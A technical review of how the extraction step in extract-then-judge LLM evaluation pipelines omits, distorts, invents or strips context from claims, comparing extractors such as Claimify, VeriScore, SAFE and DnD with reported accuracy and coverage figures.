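# Extraction errors in LLM pipelines that extract first and judge second

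## What the extraction step does and how it can fail

Developers use language models to check text, for example to see whether a chatbot's answer is accurate, whether a document suits a search query, or whether another model got a maths problem right. Many of these checks run in two steps. In the first, called the extraction step, a program, usually a language model, turns the text into something shorter or more regular, such as a list of claims or a completed form. In the second, a model judges the result, often without access to the original text. Without that access, it can't detect that the extraction step has dropped a sentence.

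Let x be the source, meaning the original text, log or recording. The extractor E turns it into an extract, z = E(x), and the judge J returns a verdict, J(z). A check with no extraction step would return J(x). The judge usually gets other material too, such as search results or an answer key, and J includes that material. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly the same setup, with a "compressor" model feeding a "predictor" model. It treats the compressor as a noisy channel, a line that loses part of the message. It also points out that, in practice, the accuracy of the final output does not show which of the two models is responsible for it.

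### Four forms of extract

The examples from here on use this short source: "The trial enrolled 212 patients. Pain fell 30% among those who completed the course. Two patients withdrew with liver injury."

The extract may be a list of claims. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) studied a pipeline in which a language model splits a text into claims and a search finds evidence for each one. A verifier then scores, from 0 to 1, how far the evidence entails the claim (evidence entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the evidence is). A program takes the harmonic mean of the scores and labels the text supported if the result is above 0.5. This design is called decompose-then-verify. The trial text would yield three claims, one per sentence. Builders like the design because it shows which claims are wrong, which a single verdict on a long answer does not. Some pipelines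 combine the verdicts more strictly. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) gives the rule as a logical "and", V = v₁ ∧ v₂ ∧ … ∧ vₚ, so one false claim makes the whole text count as false. Under that rule, an extractor can flip the verdict by adding one false claim or by dropping the only false one.

Summaries, by contrast, are used to shorten the input, because models get worse as their input grows and long inputs cost money. In a simplified research assistant that He and colleagues built, small compressors feeding a larger model recovered 99% of a leading model's accuracy at 26% of the cost. In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*, Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to cut documents to about 80 or 120 tokens (word pieces) before a judge rated each one's relevance to a search query.

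Exams for language models usually grade an answer parsed from the response. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) told 36 models to end each response with "Final answer:" and the answer. Their baseline used a regular expression (a text pattern) to extract whatever followed those words, and a program compared it with the answer key. Neither step needs a language model, so the method takes little compute. If the question is how far pain fell among patients who completed the course, the extract from the trial text is "30%".

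The extraction step can also fill in fields, typically in JSON, a format of named values that other software can read. The trial text becomes something like "enrolled: 212, pain change among completers: −30%, withdrawals with liver injury: 2". Model providers offer a mode that, according to *ExtractBench* (2026), blocks every token that would break the required form, but the content can still be wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that enters "American country music artist" where the text supports only "country music artist", an entry that passes every format check. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) tested a three-stage pipeline for consumer complaints. When he cut, compressed or muddled the evidence, the rate of successful outputs fell in all nine comparisons with clean evidence,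 while the rate of well-formed outputs rose in all nine, though three of those rises were within the margin of error.

### Four ways an extract can go wrong

| Error | What happens | An extract of the trial text that commits it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The extract lacks something the source asserts | "The trial enrolled 212 patients. Pain fell 30% among those who completed the course." |
| Distortion | Something in the extract changes what the source asserts | "Pain fell 30% among all 212 patients." |
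| Invention | Something in the extract has no basis in the source | "The trial was double-blind." |
| Lost context | An otherwise accurate claim lacks a condition, referent or logical link | "Pain fell 30%." |

Suppose the judge must decide whether a text gives any reason to worry about safety. For the omission in the table, the correct answer is yes for x but no for z.

Lost context is the hardest of the four to spot, because every word of "Pain fell 30%" comes from the source. But patients who get no relief may be the most likely to quit, so the figure for everyone enrolled could be much lower. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) uses the label "undercutter" for evidence like this, which supports a claim locally but is defeated by missing conditions or omitted contrary facts. Extraction can also drop the links between facts. An extractor might split the last sentence of the trial text into "Two patients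 withdrew" and "Two patients had liver injury". Both are accurate, but they no longer show that these were the same two people.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, argue that people cannot consistently judge whether a claim has enough context just by looking at it, and propose comparing fact-checking verdicts instead. They take a claim C and write a second version, C_max, with as much context as possible. They then search for evidence on each version separately and compare the verdicts. On their account, missing context is a problem only if restoring it would change the verdict. "Pain fell 30%" would fail this test if the trial's published results gave 18% for all patients, since a fact-checker would then reject the short claim and accept the full one. A claim about "the court" that halted the Florida recount passes, because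 only one court fits that description.

Other papers classify these errors differently. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material that a reader could not infer from it. These correspond roughly to distortion and invention. Hu and colleagues list omission, ambiguity, altered meaning and over-decomposition, which means splitting into too many redundant claims. Over-decomposition need not misstate anything, but it gives a repeated fact extra weight when the program combines the scores.

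Extraction errors are often omissions, whereas research on hallucination concentrates on what a model adds. He et al. sorted their compressor's errors into summaries with a wrong answer (36.3%), no answer (33.3%) or only some of the information needed for the answer (30.4%). Nearly two thirds of the failures were therefore omissions, which a reader can't detect from z alone.

### Two error rates

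Two rates measure most extraction errors. The omission rate is the fraction of claims in the source x that are missing from the extract z. The non-entailment rate is the fraction of claims in z that x does not entail. Coverage, the share of the source's checkable content that appears in the extract, is one minus the omission rate.

Suppose an extract reads "The trial enrolled 212 patients. Pain fell 30% among all 212 patients. The trial was double-blind." It omits two of the source's three claims, the figure for completers and the liver injuries, so the omission rate is 67%. The source doesn't entail two of the extract's three claims, the figure for all 212 patients and the double-blinding, so the non-entailment rate is also 67%. The distorted pain figure counts in both rates because the original claim is missing and the source doesn't support its replacement. An extract that loses context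 and says only "Pain fell 30%" can be missed by both rates if whoever does the counting takes it to mean the figure for completers.

The rates are the complements of two standard statistics, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the items a method returns that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct items that it returns. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriScore, a method that extracts only verifiable claims, and found that the source entailed 99.2% of the extracted claims, but that these claims covered only 56.1% of the verifiable pieces of information in the sentences.

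Both rates depend on how finely someone divides the text into claims, and there is no natural place to stop dividing. Both also weight every claim equally, so omitting the liver injuries counts as much as omitting the enrolment figure.

### The verdict change rate

Builders mostly want to know whether extraction errors affect the outcome. The verdict change rate is the share of cases in which the same judge reaches a different verdict on the extract than on the full source (J(z) ≠ J(x)). Measuring it requires a second run of the judge but no human labels.

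A change in verdict can be an improvement, because J(x) is also a model's verdict and can be wrong. A judge may overlook the one relevant line in a long document and catch it in a summary. Mohtadi and colleagues compared models' relevance labels with human ones. On one of their collections, GPT-4o marked 56.7% of documents irrelevant when given the full text and 60.6% when given 80-token summaries, so at least 3.9% of its labels must have changed. Human assessors marked 68.3% irrelevant, so the overall shift was in the right direction, and agreement with the humans rose very slightly. With the same summaries, a smaller judge, Llama-3.1-8B, went from 54.0% irrelevant to 30.0%, further from the human figure.

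Where true labels exist, it is useful to count the changes that correct a wrong verdict separately from those that make a right one wrong. A pipeline that corrects 5% of verdicts and makes another 5% wrong has a verdict change rate of 10%, but its accuracy is unchanged. Verdicts can also change without extraction. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, found that an identical request can get a different verdict on a second run. Running the judge twice on x shows how much of this change occurs.

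Two more statistics are common in this literature. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy within each class, so a judge that answers "supported" every time gets 50% on a two-way task, however lopsided the data. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance: κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that two graders would reach by guessing at their usual rates. The correction for chance can be large. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking AI agents that use tools, compares an automatic test of whether an answer has support with a language model's judgment of the same thing. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 cases. But the automatic test passed 20.9% of answers and the model 6.4%, and two graders guessing at those rates would agree about 75% of the time, so kappa was only 0.09.

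### Errors that arise elsewhere

A wrong verdict comes from extraction only if the claim that reaches the judge differs from the text. Suppose a checker compares the trial text with the trial's registry entry, and the text gives 212 patients where the registry gives 221. That is an error in the text, which the pipeline is meant to catch. If the search returns the entry for some other trial, the fault is in retrieval. If the judge receives the right claim and the right entry and still answers "supported", the fault is in judging.

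For parsed answers, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues similarly distinguish parsing failures, where the pattern cannot find the answer, from matching errors, where the program extracts the answer but does not treat, for example, "2.00" and "2$" as equivalent.

Guessing which stage failed is unreliable, as a case from Pavlíček and colleagues shows. The search found the sentence that refutes the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country's prosperity. The judge concluded "refuted" in its written reasoning but entered "supported" in the verdict field. Because that verdict had no supporting passage behind it, a validation rule changed it to "not enough information". Similar failures occurred in a test with small, easily searched evidence collections, where their basic system answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that had a definite answer.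 The complete evidence had reached the judge for 33 of them. The judge abstained on 15 of those, and validation rules overturned a definite verdict on the other 18. Better search would have fixed almost none of these errors, and extraction was not at fault because the claims came ready-made from benchmarks.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, a 2026 paper on training better claim splitters, lists another possible cause of error besides poor splitting, thin evidence and bad reasoning by the verifier. The human annotation can be ambiguous, so the "right" answer may itself be in doubt.

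Errors at different stages compound. Hu and colleagues write the accuracy of a decompose-then-verify pipeline as A × (1 − E_d) × (1 − E_r), where A is the verifier's accuracy on the simpler claims, E_d is the error from splitting and E_r is the accumulated error from retrieval. By this formula, if A is 90% and each error is 10%, the pipeline is right about 73% of the time. They did not measure the two error terms separately, so the formula is more useful for understanding how errors combine than for calculating a pipeline's actual accuracy.

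### Faithful to the source, even where the source is false

The extractor should write 212, as the source does, even if the real number appears to be 221. An extract has to be faithful to the source, whether or not the source is correct.

The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes faithfulness, which is consistency with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the facts of the world. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of hard cases in summarization, gives an example. If a passage states that water has a smell, a summary stating that water is odourless is factual but unfaithful. Entailment already makes this distinction, because it concerns what would have to be true if the source were true, not whether the source is true.

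If the extractor writes 221, it makes a silent correction, a distortion that replaces an error in the source with the correct statement without flagging the change. The judge returns "supported" because 221 matches the registry, and the wrong number stays in the text undetected.

A looser standard is defensible for summaries meant for people, because a reader loses little by learning something extra and true. Maynez and colleagues argue that additions from background knowledge are acceptable if they make a summary better and are factually right, and Bao and colleagues label true or sensible additions "benign". But when a judge scores x by reading z, anything the extractor added is counted as part of x. If a text contains one right claim and one wrong claim, half of its claims are right. If the extractor adds one true claim of its own, the score rises to two thirds, even though the text hasn't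 changed.

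## Splitting a text into claims: accuracy, coverage and missing context

A claim extractor is usually a language model prompted to turn each sentence into short, checkable statements. With a plain prompt, it makes errors that are easy to miss at first glance. Microsoft's blog post *Claimify*, about a more elaborate extractor, describes a trial in which GPT-4o wrote an overview of emerging markets and then listed the claims in it. The overview said the UN had found that contaminated water made many residents of Derna, Libya, ill. The list split this into "The U.N. found contaminated water in Derna, Libya" and "Contaminated water in Derna, Libya, caused many residents to fall ill." The first claim misstates the UN's finding, which was that the water had caused the illness, and the second presents that finding as fact without attributing it to the UN. The list also included opinions, such as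 that strategies should consider public health, and omitted a forecast that Argentina's inflation would exceed 300%.

### From FActScore to Claimify

Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023 and applied it to biographies written by language models. A model splits each sentence into "atomic facts", a judge checks each fact against Wikipedia, and the score is the percentage that Wikipedia supports. Splitting sentence by sentence leaves many claims without a named subject. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example "He was a director", which a judge can't verify without knowing who "he" is.

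SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) adds two corrective steps after the split. One model call rewrites each claim to stand alone, using the whole answer as context, and another discards claims that aren't relevant to the question. SAFE then checks the remaining claims with Google Search. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, object that the extra calls are expensive and that the relevance check discards valid claims. They found 39 problems in the 57 claims that SAFE extracted from one 19-sentence answer. Many claims were near-repeats, such as "A priori knowledge is justified using logic" and "A priori knowledge is based on logic". One answer is too small a sample to estimate a failure rate.

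VeriScore (Song and colleagues, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims and uses a single prompt. The model sees a sentence with the three sentences before it and the one after, and returns either a list of self-contained claims or "No verifiable claim". DnD, Wanner and colleagues' extractor, also uses only one call and returns two parallel lists, one of bare claims and one of the same claims with context added.

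Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's own extractor, divides the work into stages with separate model calls. A program first splits the answer into sentences and attaches the question and some neighbouring sentences to each.

In the selection stage, the model decides whether a sentence contains anything verifiable. It drops sentences that are only advice, opinion or speculation, and removes the unverifiable parts of mixed ones. For example, if a sentence says neutron stars spin at "mind blowing" speeds of up to 600 rotations per second, the model removes "mind blowing" and keeps the figure. It does this three times, and a sentence moves to the next stage if at least two runs find verifiable content.

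In Claimify's disambiguation stage, the model looks for wording that can be read in more than one way. Suppose a sentence reports that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B. Both companies may have made both advances, or each may have made one. If the context shows that A builds solar panels and B reduces farms' water use, most readers would settle on the second reading, and the model rewrites the sentence to match it. If the context describes both firms only as "environmental pioneers", Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any part that was clear.

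In the decomposition stage, the model splits what remains into standalone claims. It puts inferred words in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that a later reader can distinguish them from what the text states.

Dropping ambiguous sentences avoids some distortions but causes omissions. When Microsoft ran Claimify on the emerging-markets overview, Claimify discarded the sentence about the UN and the contaminated water because the model could not determine whether the closing remark about the need for better water management was the UN's view or the writer's. The plain prompt had misstated the finding about illness, but Claimify omitted it entirely, so a judge working from Claimify's list could not check it.

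### Accuracy and coverage on 396 long answers

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with VeriScore, SAFE and DnD. They ran all four on the same 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the differences come from the prompts and stages, not the model. The texts were 396 Microsoft Copilot answers containing 6,490 sentences. Two annotators labelled whether each sentence contained a factual claim, and 63% of the sentences in the final sample did.

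To measure accuracy, GPT-4o judged whether the sentence, its context and the question together entail each extracted claim. To measure coverage, GPT-4o broke each sentence into pieces of information, called elements, marked each one verifiable or unverifiable, and checked which ones the extracted claims contained. This is stricter than a sentence-level test, which checks only whether the extractor found something in the sentence. From a sentence about the flag's 50 stars and 13 stripes, an extractor could produce "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" and pass the sentence-level test despite omitting both numbers.

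| Extractor | Claims judged for accuracy | Claims the source entails | Verifiable elements captured | Unverifiable elements kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

DnD's error rate amounts to about 3,000 unsupported claims, or nearly eight per answer, compared with about one unsupported claim for every three answers with Claimify. The most common errors were outside knowledge and bad inference. One claim mentioned "NASA's Curiosity rover" when the answer had never connected the rover with NASA. Another placed the Eiffel Tower's early critics at the 1889 World's Fair. Splitting can also create a false claim using only the source's own words. Microsoft gives the example of a sentence describing cars and trucks together as the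 largest source of greenhouse gases from transportation, from which an extractor might produce the claim that cars alone are the largest source.

VeriScore produces the fewest unsupported claims but omits the most content, missing 44% of what could be checked. Much of this loss occurs before any splitting, because VeriScore returned no claims for about a third of the sentences that annotators had marked as factual. This is a serious fault in a check meant to catch errors, because omitted content never reaches the judge, whereas an unsupported claim does and can be traced back to the text.

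Higher coverage can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't always. Claimify's coverage is 31 percentage points higher than VeriScore's, with no statistically significant difference in accuracy. DnD's coverage is another 4.6 points higher than Claimify's, but it produces unsupported claims at about eleven times the rate and turns most of the opinions in the text into claims.

The comparison favours Claimify in two ways. First, the coverage figures exclude sentences that Claimify dropped as ambiguous, as it would have dropped the one about the UN. This probably matters little, because only 9% of sentences were excluded for any reason, including 8% that were sentence fragments, headings and the like. The definition of "verifiable" may matter more. One of the authors was among the three annotators and settled most of the disagreements, and the annotation guidelines define the term the same way as Claimify's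 prompts. VeriScore's developers may have defined it differently, in which case some of VeriScore's omissions reflect a different view of what can be checked.

### How far to trust a coverage score

Language models produced most of these figures, so their reliability depends on how well a model can grade another model's extract. Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed a random sample of 80 sentences by hand and found that GPT-4o had divided 76 of them into elements correctly. They also reviewed 806 of its decisions about whether the claims covered an element, and disagreed with 25.

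But in 24 of the 25 errors, GPT-4o gave credit for an element that the claims did not contain, so the reported coverage is probably a little too high. In one case, the extracted claims included "Music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals" and "Dopamine is a brain chemical". GPT-4o counted these as covering the statement that music can stimulate the release of dopamine, which doesn't follow, since music might release only other chemicals. In another, the claims contained every part of a relationship, but no claim connected the parts. Splitting a text tends to break such links, and a grader that fills them in from its own knowledge won't detect that they are missing.

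The accuracy scores have a similar problem. The authors labelled 80 claims, and their labels differed from GPT-4o's on five, including three that GPT-4o had wrongly passed. GPT-4o therefore can't establish that an extractor is 99% accurate, because nearly 4% of the claims could be unsupported and still pass. Its scores can still separate DnD from the rest. The main alternative, a small model trained to recognise entailment, did worse. Its labels differed from the authors' on 32 of the 80 claims in one set-up and 12 in another.

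Estimates of how much the same extractor omits also vary widely. Wan and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to compare a set of answers with the claims VeriScore had extracted from them and list what was missing. The missing claims equaled 9.5% to 18.7% of the number extracted, depending on which model had written the answer. That is roughly 9% to 16% of all claims, extracted and missing, far below the 44% that Metropolitansky and Larson found. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, three researchers rated claims from 429 sentences without knowing which method had produced them, and found VeriScore about as complete as FActScore.

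These results don't strictly conflict, because the texts, models and units of counting all differ. But part of the gap may come from the order in which the grader works. Omissions are harder to notice when the grader starts from the finished list than when it divides the source into elements before seeing the extract and then has to account for each one.

*DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) replaces the large grading model with a small one trained to compute three scores. Completeness is the probability that the claims, taken together, entail the original text. Correctness is the share of claims that the original entails. Semantic entropy measures repetition. The model groups claims that entail one another into clusters and computes −Σ P(C) log P(C), where P(C) is the share of claims in cluster C. The three distinct claims in the trial text from the previous section would score log 3, or 1.10. If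 the extractor repeated the enrolment figure in other words, the four claims would form three clusters and the score would fall to 1.04.

The third score, entropy, is necessary because an extractor could get full marks on completeness and correctness by returning the text unsplit, which has an entropy of zero. Entropy is not useful alone, since Llama-3.2-3B had the highest entropy of any model that Huang tested but only 11% of its claims were correct. The grader may also be less reliable on data unlike its training data. It was 99.1% accurate on test data that Huang generated in the same way as the training data, but only 83% accurate on SNLI and 72% on MultiNLI, two public collections of entailment problems. Ordinary entailment models reached about 95% and 94% on these collections.

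### Measurements on newer models

Stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o. Later studies use different texts and tests, so their results are only roughly comparable with the 2024 figures.

Coverage seems to have risen slightly. In *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that write expert reports, GPT-5-mini extracted the claims and about 91% of the verifiable ones reached the verification stage, compared with 87.6% for Claimify using GPT-4o. But DEER's grader, GPT-5, was lenient, giving credit whenever a claim's core information was present. "Pain fell 30%" might well pass even if the original sentence was only about patients who completed the course.

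Human corrections gave similar results. Wan and colleagues had ten annotators edit the claims that their own extractor, FaStfact, had drawn from 400 long answers. On average, the annotators left 14.8 claims per answer unchanged, revised 0.9, removed 1.2 and added 2.2. The corrected lists averaged 17.9 claims, and the extractor had missed about 12% of them. These annotators also started from an existing list, so the extractor may have missed more claims than they found.

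Unlike the older extractors, FaStfact reads many sentences at once. Wan and colleagues varied how much text the model read at a time, and the number of extracted claims came closest to the annotators' count at 28 sentences or more, up to the whole answer. Similar counts don't show that the claims themselves match, but the result casts doubt on the sentence-by-sentence method that most extractors took from FActScore. A model that reads one sentence at a time can't extract a claim that spans several sentences, or detect that it has already extracted a claim.

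Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and three small open models. They counted how many of the names, dates and numbers in the source appeared in at least one claim. On sentences from Wikipedia, all four models kept at least 99%. On 1,000 news items, where headlines and summaries pack more into each sentence, the results were lower:

| Model | Names, dates and numbers kept in news items |
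|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12b | 94.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 82.4% |

The count relies on matching strings, so some harmless rewording counts as loss. When a second call listed the missing items, Gemini's figure rose to 99.8%, while Qwen3-8B reached only 88.3% with the same help. For an extractor as capable as Gemini, a simple program that compares names and numbers can recover most of these omissions, but not a lost "if" or "because".

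Model choice still makes a large difference. Huang's grader gave Qwen3-32B 95.7% for completeness and Llama-3.2-3B 24.4%, although Qwen3-32B also wrote the grader's training data, which may have helped it. Pipelines don't always use the best model available. For a Japanese benchmark published in October 2026, in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues extracted claims with Llama-3-8B, a model from 2024. The last of their five steps checked that each claim was objectively verifiable, but 9.1% of the 1,913 claims were still opinions or other statements that nobody could evaluate. All three annotators normally had to agree before a claim got that label.

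By late 2026 developers had stronger models than any of these, so current extractors can probably do better. None of these studies repeated Metropolitansky and Larson's test for lost context, so it is less certain that newer models lose less of it.

### When lost context changes the verdict

Sometimes it becomes clear only after the fact-check that an extracted claim lacks context. Metropolitansky and Larson illustrate this with an invented sentence about a podcast episode on electric vehicles, in which Jane Doe's free-market views clash with John Smith's support for government regulations. An extractor produces the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", which seems complete. But a search may find Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare, and the judge will then reject the claim, even though the original sentence never said that Smith supports regulation in general.

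They ask up to three questions when comparing a claim C with its fully contextualised version, C_max: whether the evidence found for C supports C, whether the evidence found for C_max supports C_max, and whether the evidence found for C also supports C_max. Together with the case in which C needs no more context, the answers give seven possible results. The last column shows how often each occurred for Claimify with Google Search.

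| Result | What the test finds | Acceptable? | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C already has all its context | Yes | 16.3% |
| 2 | Each version's evidence supports it, and C's evidence also supports C_max | Yes | 47.6% |
| 3 | Each version's evidence supports it, but C's evidence does not support C_max | No | 7.9% |
| 4 | C's evidence supports both versions, but C_max's own evidence does not support C_max | Yes | 5.8% |
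| 5 | Evidence supports C, but neither search supports C_max | No | 6.5% |
| 6 | Evidence supports C_max but not C | No | 5.0% |
| 7 | Evidence supports neither version | Yes | 10.8% |

Result 4 counts in C's favour because the shorter claim led to better evidence. Result 3 counts against C, even though the verdicts agree. The paper's example is "Miller has been described as an architect", taken from a sentence about the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A search for the short claim might find a John Miller who designs buildings. The judge would then reach the correct verdict but cite a page about a different man.

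Across all four extractors and two search engines, 19% to 22% of claims failed the test. The verdict changed, as in results 5 and 6, for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims. Claimify did best, but by less than three percentage points, so extractors that differ widely in coverage lose context at nearly the same rate.

Lost context probably doesn't account for all of these failures. A longer claim contains more details, and the judge had instructions to reject a claim if any detail lacked support. The searches returned only short snippets, so C_max could fail because no snippet mentioned the podcast. Running the test on two copies of each claim would show how many verdicts change by chance.

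An extractor can drop a condition that a claim depends on. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) quotes an answer about what would happen to the price of gold if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more" without the condition, so the judge has to assess a forecast that the answer didn't make.

Liu and colleagues had four annotators examine 451 claims that SAFE had extracted, and 12.7% were incomplete. Of these, 51% lacked a condition, 38% had an ambiguous name or term, and 6% lacked one side of a comparison. Replacing "he" with a name, the usual remedy, therefore doesn't fix most of the incomplete claims. The annotators also found that extraction lost an average of 1.24 facts about timing or cause per answer, compared with 24.5 facts extracted.

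VeriFact, the pipeline that Liu and colleagues built, uses three models to look for incomplete and missing claims, then has a model rewrite every claim that at least one of them flags. Single models agreed poorly with the human labels, with an average kappa of 0.33, but the three together caught 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the missing ones. After rewriting, VeriFact had 19.2% fewer incomplete claims than the best competing method. Because one flag is enough, it also rewrites many claims that had nothing wrong with them. Liu and colleagues consider this harmless because a sound claim can stay correct when a model revises it, but that holds only if the added context is correct.

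### Errors that arrive with added context

Wanner and colleagues show how adding context to claims can spread an error. In their example, a model-written biography calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. Splitting that sentence gives three claims: he was a director, he worked in 1930s cinema, and he was highly influential in directing. Only the second is false. If the extractor then adds context to each claim, all three mention the 1930s and are therefore false.

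Adding context before splitting causes the opposite problem. It copies the phrase "an American filmmaker" into each sentence about Tarantino, and each sentence then yields the claim that Tarantino is an American filmmaker. The same true fact is counted several times, which raises the score.

These choices have large effects on factuality scores. Wanner and colleagues scored the same set of biographies from 12 language models in several ways. FActScore's average was 33.0% with bare claims and 46.0% with context added after splitting. Their own judge, DnDScore, receives both the bare claim and the version with context, and is told to verify only the bare claim. Its averages ranged from 41.5% to 61.5%, depending on how the claims and context were prepared. Given this spread, two factuality scores are comparable only if the same extractor and judge produced both, and a higher score here isn't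 evidence of a better method.

Molecular Facts (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) tries to add as little context as possible to a claim. One prompt lists the ambiguities in a sentence, such as a name that several people share, and a second rewrites the sentence to resolve them. Metropolitansky and Larson object that this forces the model to resolve every ambiguity and relies on the model's memory instead of the text. When Wanner and colleagues applied the method to a claim about Liam Neeson's rise to fame, it added "the actor from Northern Ireland", so a judge would have to verify Neeson's origins as well as the original point. Tests for lost context can also introduce outside information. In three of 80 cases where GPT-4o had to add all the missing context to a claim C, producing C_max, or decide that C needed none, the output contained details from outside the source.

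Claimify's square brackets and DnDScore's paired claims both keep added context separate from what the source asserts, which seems safer than merging the two. Giving the judge more text does not always help. Niwa and colleagues found that all four open models they tested judged claims less accurately when they also received the question and the full answer.

### What counts as one claim

Most extraction prompts ask for "atomic" claims, meaning claims that can't usefully be divided further, but there is no natural point at which to stop dividing. In Metropolitansky and Larson's example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits into one claim per state. An extractor could also produce "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and "California exists". Metropolitansky and Larson therefore left atomicity out of their evaluation.

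Developers stop splitting at very different points. The prompt in *PACE* (2026), a project on hidden conflicts in user requests, defines an atomic fact as one unit worth storing in a knowledge base, with a warning against cutting a coherent statement into trivial fragments. *TriQua* (2026) breaks sentences into fixed formats, the simplest of which is two things and the relation between them. Tran and colleagues use a grammatical rule under which a claim is not atomic if it joins two clauses that each have a subject and verb, or if it contains certain kinds of subordinate clause. The plastic bag claim is already atomic by that rule, because "California and New York" is only a compound subject.

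Papers differ even on the direction of the atomicity scale. Wanner and colleagues call a method more atomic when it splits text more finely. In *Distill and Align Decomposition*, atomicity is the logarithm of the number of facts in a claim, so a higher value means a coarser claim. There is also no firm standard to measure against. *CLATTER* (2025) compares extractors with a "gold" set of atomic claims that another language model generated, because writing one by hand would have taken too long.

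*Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025) reports substantial disagreement among both human and machine annotators over how many facts a text contains and how large each should be. It attributes this to a conflict between keeping claims simple and making them independent of each other. Simple claims tend to rely on information found elsewhere, and adding that information to make them independent makes them longer.

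The gold forecast shows the conflict. VeriFact would restore the condition, giving a claim that the price could fall by 20–50% if jewellery demand disappeared. CREDENCE's grammatical test counts that "if" clause as a violation, and its repair rule splits the claim there. The split would improve the atomicity score but bring back the error that VeriFact had fixed. An extractor optimised for atomicity alone is therefore likely to lose conditions.

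In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, the average number of claims per input varied by method, from 1.7 with one method to 22.9 with FActScore's prompt. Raters found FActScore's lists complete but so repetitive that they scored near zero for uniqueness. The lists also included empty claims such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date".

Such padding raises any score that takes the percentage of correct claims. Suppose the trial text gets only the enrolment figure wrong. With one claim per sentence, two of three claims are correct, or 67%. If the extractor splits the sentence about liver injury in two, the score rises to 75%, and if it also adds "The trial had patients", to 80%. The stricter rule, under which one false claim fails the whole text, avoids this inflation. But DnD produces an average of nearly eight unsupported claims per answer, so the rule could reject an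 accurate answer because of a claim the answer never made.

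## Extractors that correct the errors they should pass on

Suppose a text says that Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles in June 1920, a year too late, and the extractor silently corrects the date to 1919. As with the trial's enrolment figure earlier, the judge returns "supported" and the error stays in the text.

A silent correction like this is harder to notice than other distortions because the judge accepts the corrected claim, so nobody has a reason to compare it with the text. If instead the text had the right year and the extractor changed it to 1920, the judge would reject the claim, and anyone who compared it with the text would find the extractor's mistake.

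Average error rates can also hide the problem, because silent corrections affect only false statements, which are usually a small part of a text. Suppose an extractor handles 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, and reproduces them all accurately except for 20 false ones, which it corrects. The source then entails 98% of the extracted claims, close to the rate for the best extractors in the previous section, but 40% of the errors never reach the judge.

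### Why a language model corrects its source

The probability a language model assigns to each token depends on the prompt and on patterns from the training data, where the Treaty of Versailles mostly appears with the year 1919. If the source in the prompt gives 1920, the prompt and the training data favour different years, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. The model may then write 1919 without marking the change.

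Song, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, measured this effect in summarizers. They chose names that the underlying model could predict without seeing the article, then replaced each one throughout with another, such as Daniel Radcliffe with Rupert Grint. They gave the summarizer the start of a correct summary and recorded the probability that the right name came next. On XSum, a collection of news articles with very condensed summaries, the probability was 55 to 63 percentage points lower for altered articles than for the originals. On CNN/DailyMail, where summaries stay closer to the article's wording, the drop was 24 to 30 points.

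A lower probability doesn't mean that the summary restored the old name, and these were small models from around 2020, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current model would restore it. A second result may apply better to current models. One training method that made summaries of ordinary articles slightly more accurate reduced the XSum gap by less than a point, so an extractor's accuracy on true text is weak evidence of how it handles false text.

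Studies disagree on which influence is usually stronger. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, cites some in which models rely too heavily on stored knowledge and others in which they follow the documents in the prompt. One possible explanation it cites is that models readily accept a text when it is the only evidence, but favour stored knowledge when something else in the prompt agrees with it. If so, an extractor would be more likely to correct a wrong answer when the prompt also contains the answer key.

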